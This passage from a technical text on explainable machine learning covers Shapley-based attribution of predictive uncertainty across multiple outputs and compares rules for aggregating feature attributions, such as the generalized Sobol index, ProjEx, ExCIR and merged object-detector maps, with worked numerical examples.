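Cosine similarity does not reveal this problem because sampled Shapley values spread the uncertainty almost evenly over the 11 features. Two nearly even lists of positive scores have a high cosine similarity even if their rankings are unrelated. The deletion test also barely separates the useful rankings from the random ones.

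The last column shows what happened when Schiller and colleagues set one feature to four standard deviations above its average, which should make the network less certain. The score is the improvement in the feature's rank divided by its old rank. A move from fourth place to first scores 0.75, and a fall from second place to sixth scores −2. LRP and the two gradient methods responded as expected. On the digit images, however, all the methods scored below zero when Schiller and colleagues inverted the colours in parts of the image. They could not determine whether the attributions or the test was at fault.

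Deletion is an especially awkward test for uncertainty attributions, because removing a feature creates unusual inputs that may make the network more uncertain, even if that feature had been a source of uncertainty. On the digit images, the attribution methods hardly agreed on which examples had good deletion scores (average rank correlation 0.04). The evaluation covered only two datasets and small networks, so its ranking of the methods may not hold on other datasets or larger networks.

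### A feature that no column shows

An attribution table with a column for every mean and every variance can still miss an important feature. Suppose a company forecasts the output of two solar farms, and each forecast is Gaussian with a fixed mean and a standard deviation of 1 megawatt. Feature x indicates whether the sky has scattered clouds or a single large weather front. The errors at the two farms are independent under scattered clouds but have a correlation of 0.92 under a front.

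The weather front doesn't change the mean or variance of either farm's output, so x scores 0 in all four columns. But it matters to the company because it raises the standard deviation of the farms' total output from 1.41 to 1.96 megawatts. This standard deviation is √(2 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation. The zero scores follow from the theorem that Shapley values treat each output separately. Detecting the effect of x requires a target that describes both outputs together.

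Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, build such targets from entropy, which measures how unpredictable a random quantity is. For a quantity Y with probability density p, it is

H(Y) = −∫ p(y) log p(y) dy

For a coin toss, a sum over the two sides replaces the integral. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time has 0.06. For a Gaussian,

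H(Y) = ½ log(2πe σ²)

so doubling the standard deviation adds 0.69 nats. The mean does not appear in the formula, and a feature that affects only the mean scores 0.

The same definition covers several outputs if p is their joint density. For two Gaussian outputs, the joint entropy is

H(Y₁, Y₂) = H(Y₁) + H(Y₂) + ½ log(1 − ρ²)

Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.92 therefore lowers the joint entropy by about 0.94 nats (a change of ½ log(1 − 0.8464)), because each farm's output can now be predicted more closely from the other's. Once the company knows one output, the standard deviation of the other is only 0.39 megawatts.

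Risk can rise even when joint entropy falls. The weather front lowers the joint entropy of the two outputs but makes their total harder to predict. A company that has to cover shortfalls in the total should therefore explain the variance of the total rather than the joint entropy.

The total correlation measures the dependence between outputs. It is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

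TC(Y) = H(Y₁) + … + H(Yₘ) − H(Y₁, …, Yₘ)

The total correlation is 0 if the outputs are independent and positive otherwise. In the example it rises from 0 to 0.94. It measures the strength of the dependence but not its direction, so a correlation of −0.92 would give the same value, although the total output would then be very stable.

Entropy has a practical advantage over variance as a target because its scores don't depend on the output's unit. Changing the unit from years to months adds the same constant, log 12, to the entropy for every input, and this constant cancels in the Shapley formula. We can therefore add entropy scores for outputs with different units, which would be meaningless for variance scores.

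Attributions of entropy still depend on the baseline. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) explains the entropy of a classifier's probabilities with integrated gradients. If a photo has an entropy of 0.6 and a black baseline image has 0.7, the scores add up to the difference, −0.1, even though the classifier is quite uncertain about the photo. Perez and colleagues instead search for a similar image that the classifier assigns to the same class with almost no uncertainty, and use it as the baseline. The scores then account for nearly all of the photo's entropy.

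### Three levels of uncertainty

Koenen and colleagues calculate Shapley values for entropy at three levels:

1. Each output alone, H(Yₜ | x). This level ignores dependence.
2. Each output given the earlier ones, H(Yₜ | Y₁, …, Yₜ₋₁, x). This is the uncertainty that remains about an output once the earlier ones are known.
3. All outputs jointly, H(Y₁, …, Yₘ | x).

At every level, v(S) is the average entropy when the features in S have their actual values and the others take values from the background data. The scores add up to the entropy for this input minus the average entropy. A positive score means the feature makes the forecast more uncertain than usual.

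Their first proposition links the second and third levels. For every feature i,

φᵢ(joint) = Σₜ φᵢ(output t given earlier outputs)

The proof uses the chain rule of entropy, by which the joint entropy is the entropy of the first output, plus that of the second given the first, and so on. Shapley values preserve sums, so the scores add up in the same way. If the outputs are independent once the inputs are known, earlier outputs give no information about later ones and the first two levels are identical.

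The second proposition isolates dependence:

φᵢ(TC) = Σₜ φᵢ(output t alone) − φᵢ(joint)

It follows from the definition of total correlation, again because Shapley values preserve sums. The left-hand side is the feature's dependence score, which is positive if the feature makes the outputs more dependent than usual.

For the solar farms, suppose half of all days have a weather front. The average joint entropy is then 0.47 nats below its value for independent farms. On a day with a front, x has these scores:

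| Target | Farm 1 | Farm 2 | Both farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each output alone | 0 | 0 | – |
| Each output given the earlier ones | 0 | −0.47 | – |
| Joint entropy | – | – | −0.47 |
| Total correlation | – | – | 0.47 |

The second row depends on the order of the outputs. If farm 2 came first, farm 1 would receive the −0.47, but the joint score and the dependence score would stay the same. Forecasts for successive hours have a natural order, but two solar farms do not, nor do a patient's age and metabolic risk.

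### Estimating the entropies

If a model returns the means, variances and correlations of a Gaussian distribution, all three levels have exact formulas. The first level uses only the variances. The second uses the variance left in each output once the earlier outputs are known. The third uses the determinant of the covariance matrix, which contains all the variances and covariances.

Models that generate a forecast one step at a time give the distribution of each output given the earlier ones. Averaging the entropy of that distribution over many simulated forecasts gives the second level, and adding these averages across steps gives the third. The first level requires extra work, because the distribution of a later output by itself is a mixture over all possible earlier outputs.

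Other models only produce samples. Koenen and colleagues consider three ways to estimate entropy from them:

- Fit a Gaussian distribution to the samples. This is fast but wrong if the samples are skewed or contain many extreme values.
- Use the distances between neighbouring samples, which are larger when the outcomes are more spread out. This assumes little about the distribution but needs many samples when there are many outputs.
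- Use a Gaussian copula. This estimates the distribution of each output separately, converts the values to a Gaussian scale and measures the correlations there. The individual distributions can have any shape, but the dependence between them has to be of the Gaussian kind.

More samples do not always help. For a forecasting model whose steps had heavy tails, the error of the Gaussian fit grew with the number of samples, because with few samples a second error in the opposite direction had partly cancelled it. The copula reduced the problem but did not remove it.

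### Four features with known roles

Koenen and colleagues first tested the three levels on an artificial distribution with four outputs and four features. They explained the distribution itself, so there was no trained model that could have learned the wrong pattern. Feature x₁ affects only the means. The other features enter through

σₜ² = exp(0.5 · x₂ · t + 0.8 · x₃)

r = tanh(−0.6 · x₃ + 1.25 · x₄)

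where t is the position of the output and r is the correlation between neighbouring outputs. Feature x₂ therefore affects the variances, more strongly for later outputs. Feature x₃ affects the variances and the correlations, and x₄ affects only the correlations.

They explained the input (1, 1, 1, 1.75), for which r is about 0.92. The scores for each output alone follow from the formula for the variance, because the features average 0 in the background data:

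| Feature | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| x₃ | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At this level, x₁ and x₄ look equally irrelevant. At the second level, x₁ still scores 0, but x₄ lowers the entropy more than any other feature, because it makes later outputs easier to predict from earlier ones.

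### Bike rentals over a day

The next test used a trained model that predicts bike rentals in eight two-hour blocks between 6:00 and 22:00 from the weather at 6:00, the previous day's rentals, the past week's temperature and the calendar. The model, a set of decision trees called NGBoost, returns a mean for each block and a full covariance matrix, so the exact formulas apply.

On one working day, low humidity in the morning reduced the uncertainty for nearly every block by itself. Its effect was smaller once the earlier blocks were known, because they already contained part of the same information.

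On one weekend day, the morning temperature lowered the joint entropy but had a large positive dependence score, so much of the reduction came from blocks becoming more dependent on each other. For example, if the joint score were −1 and the dependence score 0.8, narrower forecasts for the separate blocks would account for only 0.2 nats of the reduction. A rental company that plans for the whole day would need to know this, because errors that move together can add up.

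The features that mattered for the uncertainty also differed from those that mattered for the predicted number of rentals. Averaged over the test days, whether it was a working day strongly affected the predicted means but not the joint entropy, while the reverse was true of morning humidity and temperature. Unlike the artificial test, this one has no known correct answer, and Koenen and colleagues did not check the scores with a deletion test.

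The scores also don't distinguish between noise in the data and a lack of training data. A planner may have to accept unpredictable demand but could collect more data on rare weather. The two can be scored separately only if the model separates them, for example by using dropout.

### DeepAR and Chronos

The last experiment compared two models that forecast a day's electricity use in 12 two-hour blocks. DeepAR is a recurrent network that Koenen and colleagues trained on the electricity data. Chronos is a large pre-trained forecasting model that they used without further training. Both generate a forecast step by step.

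Each forecast used a week of past values and three calendar features, 87 inputs in all. Exact Shapley values would have required evaluating 2⁸⁷ sets of inputs, so they combined the inputs into six groups, which left 64 sets. The groups were the hour, the weekday, the month and three periods of past values. For each set, they filled in the unknown groups from 25 background examples and simulated 1,000 forecasts per example. Explaining a single forecast took up to 1.6 million simulated forecasts.

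They summarised the results for 100 forecasts by the dependence share:

Σᵢ |φᵢ(TC)| / (Σᵢ |φᵢ(joint)| + Σᵢ |φᵢ(TC)|)

For the solar farms, this share would be 0.47 / (0.47 + 0.47), or 50 percent, even though x affects only the dependence between outputs. The share is therefore useful for comparing models, but it is not the percentage of uncertainty due to dependence.

DeepAR and Chronos had similar average errors (0.127 and 0.13), but the dependence share was much larger for Chronos. The estimators gave nearly the same share for DeepAR, whose forecasts are nearly Gaussian. For Chronos, the copula and the method based on neighbouring samples gave substantially different shares. The copula may not fit the more complicated distributions that Chronos produces, and the neighbour-based method can be biased with 12 outputs. Both methods still gave Chronos a much larger share than DeepAR, so the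 direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

Koenen and colleagues describe the share too broadly, as a measure of how much joint structure a forecaster has learned. Shapley values only explain differences from the average, so if a model predicted the same strong correlation for every input, the total correlation would never change, and the dependence scores and the share would all be 0. The experiment supports the narrower claim that the inputs change the dependence between time blocks more in Chronos than in DeepAR, but only if the dependence comes from the model. Some forecasting systems add correlations afterwards, when they generate samples.

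The experiment also doesn't show which model is right about the dependence. The average error compares each block's forecast with the true value separately, so it would be the same whether a model's blocks were independent or perfectly correlated. To decide between the two models, we would need to test their forecasts for whole days, for example by checking whether the predicted range for total daily use contains the true total as often as it should.

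## Combining attributions across outputs into one ranking

An electricity forecast with 87 inputs and 12 time blocks has 1,044 attributions, even if one explains only the predicted means. Other models have far more. Oyebamiji, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *Multivariate sensitivity analysis for a large-scale climate impact and adaptation model*, studied a model that predicts how climate change will affect farming, forests, water supply and flooding in Europe. They selected 24 inputs, such as population, oil prices and demand for beef and lamb, and 18 of the model's more than 100 outputs. One score for each input-output pair makes 432 scores. The model calculates every output for 23,871 grid cells, so scoring each cell separately would produce more than ten million.

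A table of that size is too large to read easily, so people combine its columns into one score per feature. This step, called aggregation, resembles the reductions described earlier, but it comes after attribution, so anyone who doubts the ranking can still look up the separate scores. The theorem of Biccari and colleagues does not rule out aggregation, because their axioms determine the entries of the table and ranking the features does not change those entries.

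### Four rules applied to one table

A made-up model with three features and three outputs shows how much the choice of rule matters:

f₁ = 4A + B

f₂ = −4A + B

f₃ = B + 3C

If all three features are 1 and the baseline is 0, the attribution table is:

| Feature | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Four common rules turn each row into one number:

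| Feature | Signed sum | Mean absolute value | Root of summed squares | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.67 | 5.66 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1.73 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The signed sum ranks A last, while the other three rules rank it first. The mean absolute value ranks B and C equally, but squaring and taking the largest value both rank C above B because C's whole effect falls on one output.

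A scores 0 in the signed sum because its effects on f₁ and f₂ cancel. For any attribution method that is linear in the model, the signed sum gives the same scores as adding the outputs before attribution, so it has the same weakness. Cancellation can also happen across examples. If a feature raises a prediction for half of the patients and lowers it for the other half, its average score may be close to zero. Avoiding this requires taking absolute values before averaging over patients as well as over outputs.

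The ranking still depends on the outputs' units when absolute values are used. Suppose the third output is a length, and someone reports it in millimetres instead of centimetres. Its column becomes 0, 10 and 30. The mean absolute values are now 2.67 for A, 4 for B and 10 for C, so C ranks first and A last, although the model has not changed. The other three rules give the same order.

The usual remedy is to divide each column by the standard deviation of its output. This removes the units, but it also treats a typical change in each output as equally important, even if one output hardly varies and another varies a lot. If people know what size of change matters to them, they can divide by that instead. For example, a planner might consider 10,000 more people at risk of flooding as serious as losing 1 percent of the forest.

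Averaging ranks is another way to remove units. In the original table, A ranks first for two outputs and last for the third, so its average rank is 1.67, ahead of B at 2 and C at 2.33. Averaging ranks discards the size of the effects, so A would have the same average rank if its scores for f₁ and f₂ were 400 and −400.

Similar outputs cause a third problem, double counting. In the original units, adding two copies of the third output makes the sums of absolute values 8 for A, 5 for B and 9 for C, so C ranks first. A still ranks first by the root of summed squares, with 5.66 to C's 5.20, but adding a third copy would raise C to 6. Only the largest absolute value stays the same no matter how many copies are added.

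Models often have outputs that nearly duplicate one another, though exact duplicates are rare. Among the 18 outputs that Oyebamiji and colleagues selected, eight describe areas of land: arable land, three types of grassland, two types of forest, unmanaged land and built-up land. Only one counts the people affected by floods. Even after rescaling, a plain sum of absolute scores would rank the inputs largely by their effect on land use. If an input turns arable land into forest, its effects on the two areas cancel in a signed sum but count twice in a sum of absolute values.

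One can average the attributions for similar outputs first and then combine the group averages. In the example, this turns the three identical columns back into one and returns A to first place. But one must decide which outputs belong together, and giving similar outputs less weight is not always right. For example, a delivery company's predictions for 20 parcels may rise and fall together even though each parcel matters to a different customer.

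### The generalized Sobol index

The Sobol index of a feature is the share of an output's variance that the feature explains by itself. Gamboa, Janon and colleagues (2013), in *Sensitivity indices for multivariate outputs*, extended it to several outputs by adding up variances:

Sᵢ = Σₖ Var(E[Yₖ | Xᵢ]) / Σₖ Var(Yₖ)

The numerator sums the variance that feature i explains in each output, and the denominator sums the outputs' total variances. The index is therefore an average of the separate outputs' indices, weighted by each output's share of the summed variance.

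Suppose the features A, B and C in the made-up model are independent and each has a variance of 1. The outputs then have variances of 17, 17 and 10. Feature A explains 16/17 of the first two and none of the third, so its generalized index is

(17 · 16/17 + 17 · 16/17 + 10 · 0) / 44 = 32/44 ≈ 73%

C explains 20 percent and B explains 7 percent. The numerators, 32, 9 and 3, are the squares of the scores given earlier by the root of summed squares. The two rules match in this way because the features are independent and the model has no interactions.

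The index handles the examples in which the squared length of the output vector failed. For the crane, it gives the angle 36 percent, although the angle has no effect on the load's distance. The other example had the outputs Y₁ = X₁ + X₁X₂ + X₂ and Y₂ = aX₁ + bX₁X₂ + X₂. The indices are

S₁ = (1 + a²) / (4 + a² + b²)

S₂ = 2 / (4 + a² + b²)

X₁ now ranks at least as high as X₂ exactly when a² ≥ 1, regardless of b. With a = 2 and b = 10, the squared length put X₂ slightly ahead, while the generalized index gives X₁ 4.6 percent and X₂ 1.9 percent. The interaction accounts for the remaining 93.5 percent, so this ranking is based on a small part of the variance. A Shapley value would also give each input half of the interaction, making the shares 51.4 and 48.6 percent.

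Estimating the index does not take more model runs when there are more outputs. The estimator draws two random inputs that have the same value for feature i and are otherwise independent, and runs the model on both. Over many such pairs, the covariance between the two values of an output equals the variance that feature i explains in it. Each run returns all the outputs, so the same pairs can be used for every output in the sum. However, the definition assumes that the features are independent, which is not true of blood measurements.

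### Why this index, and when its justification fails

Gamboa and colleagues argue for their index by considering a whole family of alternatives. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the outputs and Cᵢ the covariance matrix of the part that feature i explains. Any fixed matrix M gives a possible index

Sᵢ(M) = Tr(M Cᵢ) / Tr(M Σ)

where Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If M is the identity matrix, this is the generalized Sobol index. A diagonal M gives each output its own fixed weight, and other choices also bring in the covariances between outputs.

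The generalized Sobol index is provably the only member of this family that stays the same under every rotation and reflection of the outputs. For the crane, the shares are therefore the same whether the load's coordinates run north and east or along the two sides of the building site.

The proof first reduces M to a diagonal matrix. Covariance matrices are symmetric, so the antisymmetric part of M has no effect, and a suitable rotation makes the rest diagonal. Now take the outputs Y = (X₁, X₂), with both features having variance 1, and let λ₁ and λ₂ be the weights on the diagonal. The share of X₁ is λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂). Swapping the two outputs, which is a reflection, changes this share to λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂). The two shares are equal only if λ₁ = λ₂, so all outputs must have the same weight.

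The index also stays the same if one multiplies all outputs by the same number, but not if one rescales a single output. For Y = (aX₁, X₂), with the same two features, the share of X₁ is

S₁ = a² / (a² + 1)

In *Sensitivity analysis for multidimensional and functional outputs*, Gamboa and colleagues mistakenly print a instead of a² in the numerator of X₁'s share. The numerator must be a² because the share of X₂ is 1/(a² + 1) and the two shares add up to 1. If a = 1, each feature has a share of 50 percent. Reporting the first output in millimetres instead of centimetres then changes a to 10 and raises X₁'s share to 99 percent. In the made-up model with features A, B and C, the same change of units for the third output lowers A's share from 73 to 3 percent. The index also counts similar outputs repeatedly, because it leaves out the covariances between outputs. Adding two more copies of the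 third output would lower A's share from 73 to 50 percent.

The rotation argument therefore applies only to outputs that share a unit, such as coordinates or temperatures at different places. Rotating the outputs of the blood network would mean adding years to logits, so the uniqueness result gives no reason to prefer equal weights for such a model.

Dividing each output by its standard deviation turns the index into the plain average of the separate indices. For Y = (aX₁, X₂), the average for X₁ is 50 percent whatever the value of a, but it changes if the outputs are rotated. With a = 10, rotating the original outputs by 45 degrees gives two new outputs, and X₁ accounts for 99 percent of the variance of each, so the average rises from 50 to 99 percent.

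Outside the family, other indices are possible. Gamboa and colleagues construct several from the matrix Σ⁻¹Cᵢ, which they consider harder to estimate. The simplest single number of this kind is Tr(Σ⁻¹Cᵢ)/m, where m is the number of outputs. It survives rotation, and it also survives separate rescaling, because Σ⁻¹ cancels any change of units. But it gives every independent direction in the outputs the same weight, however small the variation in that direction. Consider the outputs

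f₁ = x₁ + 0.001x₂

f₂ = x₁

The feature x₂ hardly affects either of them. It alone determines their difference, though, so x₁ and x₂ each receive 50 percent.

### Relating each feature to all outputs at once

Some recent methods skip the attribution table and measure how closely a feature is related to the outputs as a group. One example is ProjEx, described in *Projective Operator-based Explanations for Multi-Output Prediction Models in Semiconductor Industry* (Mević, Szedmak and Krivić, 2025).

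 It works on a table Y of predictions, with one row per example and one column per output, and on a list x of the feature's values for the same examples. It then takes two steps:

1. Project x onto the space that the columns of Y span: Px = Y(YᵀY)⁻¹Yᵀx.
2. Calculate the cosine of the angle between x and its projection: ρ = x · Px / (‖x‖ ‖Px‖).

The first step is an ordinary linear regression that predicts the feature from the outputs, the reverse of the usual direction. If all variables have a mean of zero, ρ² is the share of the feature's variance that this regression explains. A feature that is an exact weighted sum of the outputs has ρ = 1.

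Before this, ProjEx selects as many features as there are outputs, using the method from *Scalable variable selection for two-view learning tasks with projection operators* (Szedmak, Huusari and colleagues, 2023). The method repeatedly picks the feature that correlates most with the outputs and least with the features already picked. With kernel functions, it can also detect nonlinear relationships.

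ProjEx avoids two of the three problems of simple aggregation. Changing an output's unit or adding a copy of it does not change the space that the outputs span, so ρ stays the same. (With exact copies, the formula requires a generalised inverse.) ProjEx has the same drawback as Tr(Σ⁻¹Cᵢ)/m. In the made-up model with features A, B and C, each feature is an exact weighted sum of the three outputs, so all three have ρ = 1 and the method cannot rank them. In the last example, x₁ and x₂ also tie at ρ = 1, although x₂ hardly matters.

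The formula also cannot produce a negative number, because x · Px equals ‖Px‖². Yet Mević and colleagues describe features with negative coefficients as lowering the outputs, as does the project page for the successor method, *eXProj* (Mević, Szedmak and Krivić, 2026). Feature A raises f₁ and lowers f₂, so no single sign can describe its effect on both. Assigning a sign would require a further choice, such as a main direction in the outputs.

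To explain one prediction, eXProj multiplies the feature's standardised value by ρ. In an example with 26 outputs for weather and air quality, the ozone level at one site two days earlier was high and had a negative ρ, so its score was strongly negative. Because ρ is the same for every prediction, any two days with the same ozone level get the same score for it, even if the model responds to ozone only in hot weather.

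Mević and colleagues compared eXProj with SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, a method for decision trees, on five datasets. They report that it was much faster, gave simpler explanations and was competitively stable. The figures for ProjEx give an idea of the sizes involved. The 2025 paper uses 3,598 runs of machines that coat silicon wafers with metal, with 104 features and 19 outputs. A second comparison, by Mević, in *Explainable Virtual Metrology in Semiconductor Industry*, uses a public dataset called osales with 12 outputs. Both measure whether a method picks the same features when the data change, and whether it also puts them in the same order:

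| Method | Wafers: same features | Wafers: same order | Wafers: seconds | osales: same features | osales: same order | osales: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProjEx | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.002 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 1.87 |
| SHAP | 0.88 | 0.54 | 54.64 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 12.24 |
| TreeInterpreter | 0.90 | 0.56 | 2.99 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 15.65 |

ProjEx was the fastest on both datasets, but its stability was the best on the wafers and the worst on osales. Stability is a weak test, since a method that always listed the features in alphabetical order would be perfectly stable. ProjEx's explanations are simpler partly because it scores only the features it has selected.

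The wafer outputs show why the order can be unreliable. They are the electrical resistivity at 17 points, its average and its standard deviation. Most of them rise and fall together, and Mević and colleagues interpret this shared variation as the general quality of the wafer. They think the order is unstable because the remaining variation is weak and does not contain enough information to rank the features. ProjEx still gives the directions of this weak variation full weight.

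In the user study of ProjEx, 80 people rated their satisfaction with its explanations at 3.25 out of 5 on average. They saw no explanations from other methods, so the rating does not show whether people would prefer ProjEx to a set of separate attributions.

### ExCIR

Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio*, take a more familiar approach. Their method, ExCIR, first scores a feature between 0 and 1 for each output, then takes a weighted average:

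CIRᵢ = Σₖ αₖ · CIR(xᵢ, yₖ)

The weights αₖ are at least 0 and add up to 1. They can be equal, in which case copies of an output count repeatedly. Sengupta and colleagues also suggest weights from canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted sum of outputs that correlates most with a feature. As printed, however, their formula gives every output the same weight.

The score for a single output has a more serious problem. Let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of the feature and the output. The printed formula simplifies to

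CIR(x, y) = ½(x̄ − ȳ)² / [Var(x) + Var(y) + ½(x̄ − ȳ)²]

The score uses only averages and variances, not which feature value goes with which output value. Suppose a feature is 1 and 3 in two examples, and the output is 5 and 7. The averages are 2 and 6 and both variances are 1, so the score is 8/10 = 0.8. Swapping the two feature values reverses the relationship but leaves the score at 0.8. If the output instead equals the feature in both examples, the two averages are equal and the score is 0.

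This contradicts the stated theorem that the score is 0 for independent variables and 1 for perfectly aligned ones. The experiments probably used a different calculation, since the rankings from ExCIR and CCA had a rank correlation of 0.979 on artificial linear data. Until it is clear which calculation they used, the printed formula is not a sound basis for ranking features.

### Does correlation with the outputs show that the model uses a feature?

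Even a correct measure of correlation would not show which features a network uses. Suppose a network uses creatinine and ignores urea. The kidneys remove both from the blood, so people with high creatinine often have high urea too, and urea will correlate with the network's predictions. If the correlation between the two is 0.9 and the only output is proportional to creatinine, ProjEx gives urea a coefficient of 0.9, even though changing a patient's urea would not change the prediction.

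The opposite error is also possible. If x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean zero, the output x₁x₂ depends on both features but is uncorrelated with either. Kernel functions can detect some such relationships, but they do not help with urea.

ProjEx and ExCIR are limited by using only the feature values and predictions for existing examples. Suppose two features are identical in the data, and one model returns the first feature while another returns the second. Their predictions are the same for every example, so any method of this kind must give both models the same scores. Telling the models apart requires changing one feature without the other and running the models again. Sengupta and colleagues present avoiding this step as an advantage. It does save time, but it also removes the evidence needed to tell whether a model uses a feature or the feature is only correlated with its output.

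Shapley values can have a similar problem when v(S) averages predictions over the data, as in the earlier example with y². Correlation scores are still useful for finding candidates among thousands of features, and a deletion test can then check those candidates.

### Adding the maps for the edges of a box

Object detectors provide a case in which aggregation is natural, because the four edges make up one box. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, start with a separate map for each edge, as Zhao and Chan do. They divide each map by its largest value and add the results:

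H_box = Σₖ Hₖ / max(Hₖ)

Every edge then has a maximum of 1, so an edge with large slopes cannot dominate the others. The rule gives A a score of 2, C a score of 1 and B a score of 0.83 when applied to the absolute values in the table for A, B and C. Changing the unit of the third output does not affect these scores. Adding two copies of that output would raise C's score to 3 and rank C first, but a box has only one of each edge.

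Dividing each map by its maximum makes a map that is bright over a wide area add more to the total than one with a single sharp peak. If an edge hardly depends on the image, its map may be mostly noise, and the division scales this noise up to the same maximum as the other maps. The sum also no longer shows which region affects which edge.

Yamauchi and colleagues tested merged maps on 1,000 objects found by the detector DETR, measuring how well the predicted box still overlapped the original. They compared the merged maps with D-RISE and their own method, VX-CODE, which both reduce the outputs to this overlap before attribution. VX-CODE builds up the image from patches, at each step adding the patch that most increases the overlap.

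| Method | What it explains | Adding regions (higher is better) | Removing regions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODAM | Four edges, then merged | 0.885 | 0.383 |
| D-RISE | Overlap | 0.881 | 0.397 |
| VX-CODE | Overlap | 0.926 | 0.238 |

VX-CODE did best, but probably not because it explains the overlap directly. D-RISE explains the same number and did slightly worse than the merged ODAM maps. VX-CODE has the advantage of choosing patches in combination, and its search optimises almost the same quantity that the test measures.

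VX-CODE can also explain the box and the class together, and the result depends on a weight α:

score = (overlap)^(1−α) · (class agreement)^α

With α = 0.01, the method mainly highlighted the front and rear of a surfboard, which determine the box. With α = 0.99, it highlighted the rear and the sea outside the box, which helped the detector recognise a surfboard. With α = 0.5, it highlighted the front, the rear and the sea. A reader who saw only one of these maps without its weight could easily misjudge the role of the sea.

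### What each rule keeps

The table compares the rules by five properties. Efficiency here means that the scores add up to a change in the outputs. Location means that the result shows which output a feature affects.

| Rule | Sign | Efficiency | Independent of units | Robust to duplicate outputs | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | Yes, for the total | Yes, for the total | No | No | No |
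| Mean absolute value | No | No | No | No | No |
| Root of summed squares | No | No | No | No | No |
| Largest absolute value | No | No | No | Yes | Only if one also names the output |
| Divide by the maximum, then add | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Generalized Sobol index | No | Shares of variance add up to 1 if one includes interactions | No | No | No |
| ProjEx | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| ExCIR as printed, equal weights | No | No | No | No | No |
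| Full attribution table | Yes | Yes, in each column | Yes, a new unit only rescales its own column | Yes, a copy only adds a column | Yes |

The mean absolute value has none of the five properties, but it is easy to understand and works well once the outputs are on a common scale and similar ones are grouped. ProjEx looks better in the table, but it does not measure the size of a feature's effect or whether the model uses the feature.

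If many outputs move together, one can also combine them into a few weighted sums instead of a single score. For the wafers, one sum could describe general quality and another the difference between the centre and the rim. The Shapley values for each sum are the same weighted sum of the original columns, so the new table has far fewer columns but keeps the signs and the efficiency property.

Anyone who publishes a single ranking should state the rule, the scale and weight of each output, and any grouping. It also helps to report how far the weights can change before the ranking changes. In the original table for A, B and C, if the third output counts w times as much as each of the others, the weighted sums of absolute values are 8 for A, 2 + w for B and 3w for C. A ranks first as long as w is below 8/3, or about 2.67. Adding two copies of the third output is equivalent to setting w = 3, and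 changing its unit from centimetres to millimetres is equivalent to setting w = 10, so both put C first.

The full table should accompany the ranking, at least as a downloadable file, so that readers can apply their own weights. Keeping it takes little extra work because aggregation already requires it. Zhao and Chan report about 2 milliseconds for one ODAM map, so even separate maps for the class and all four edges take around a hundredth of a second.
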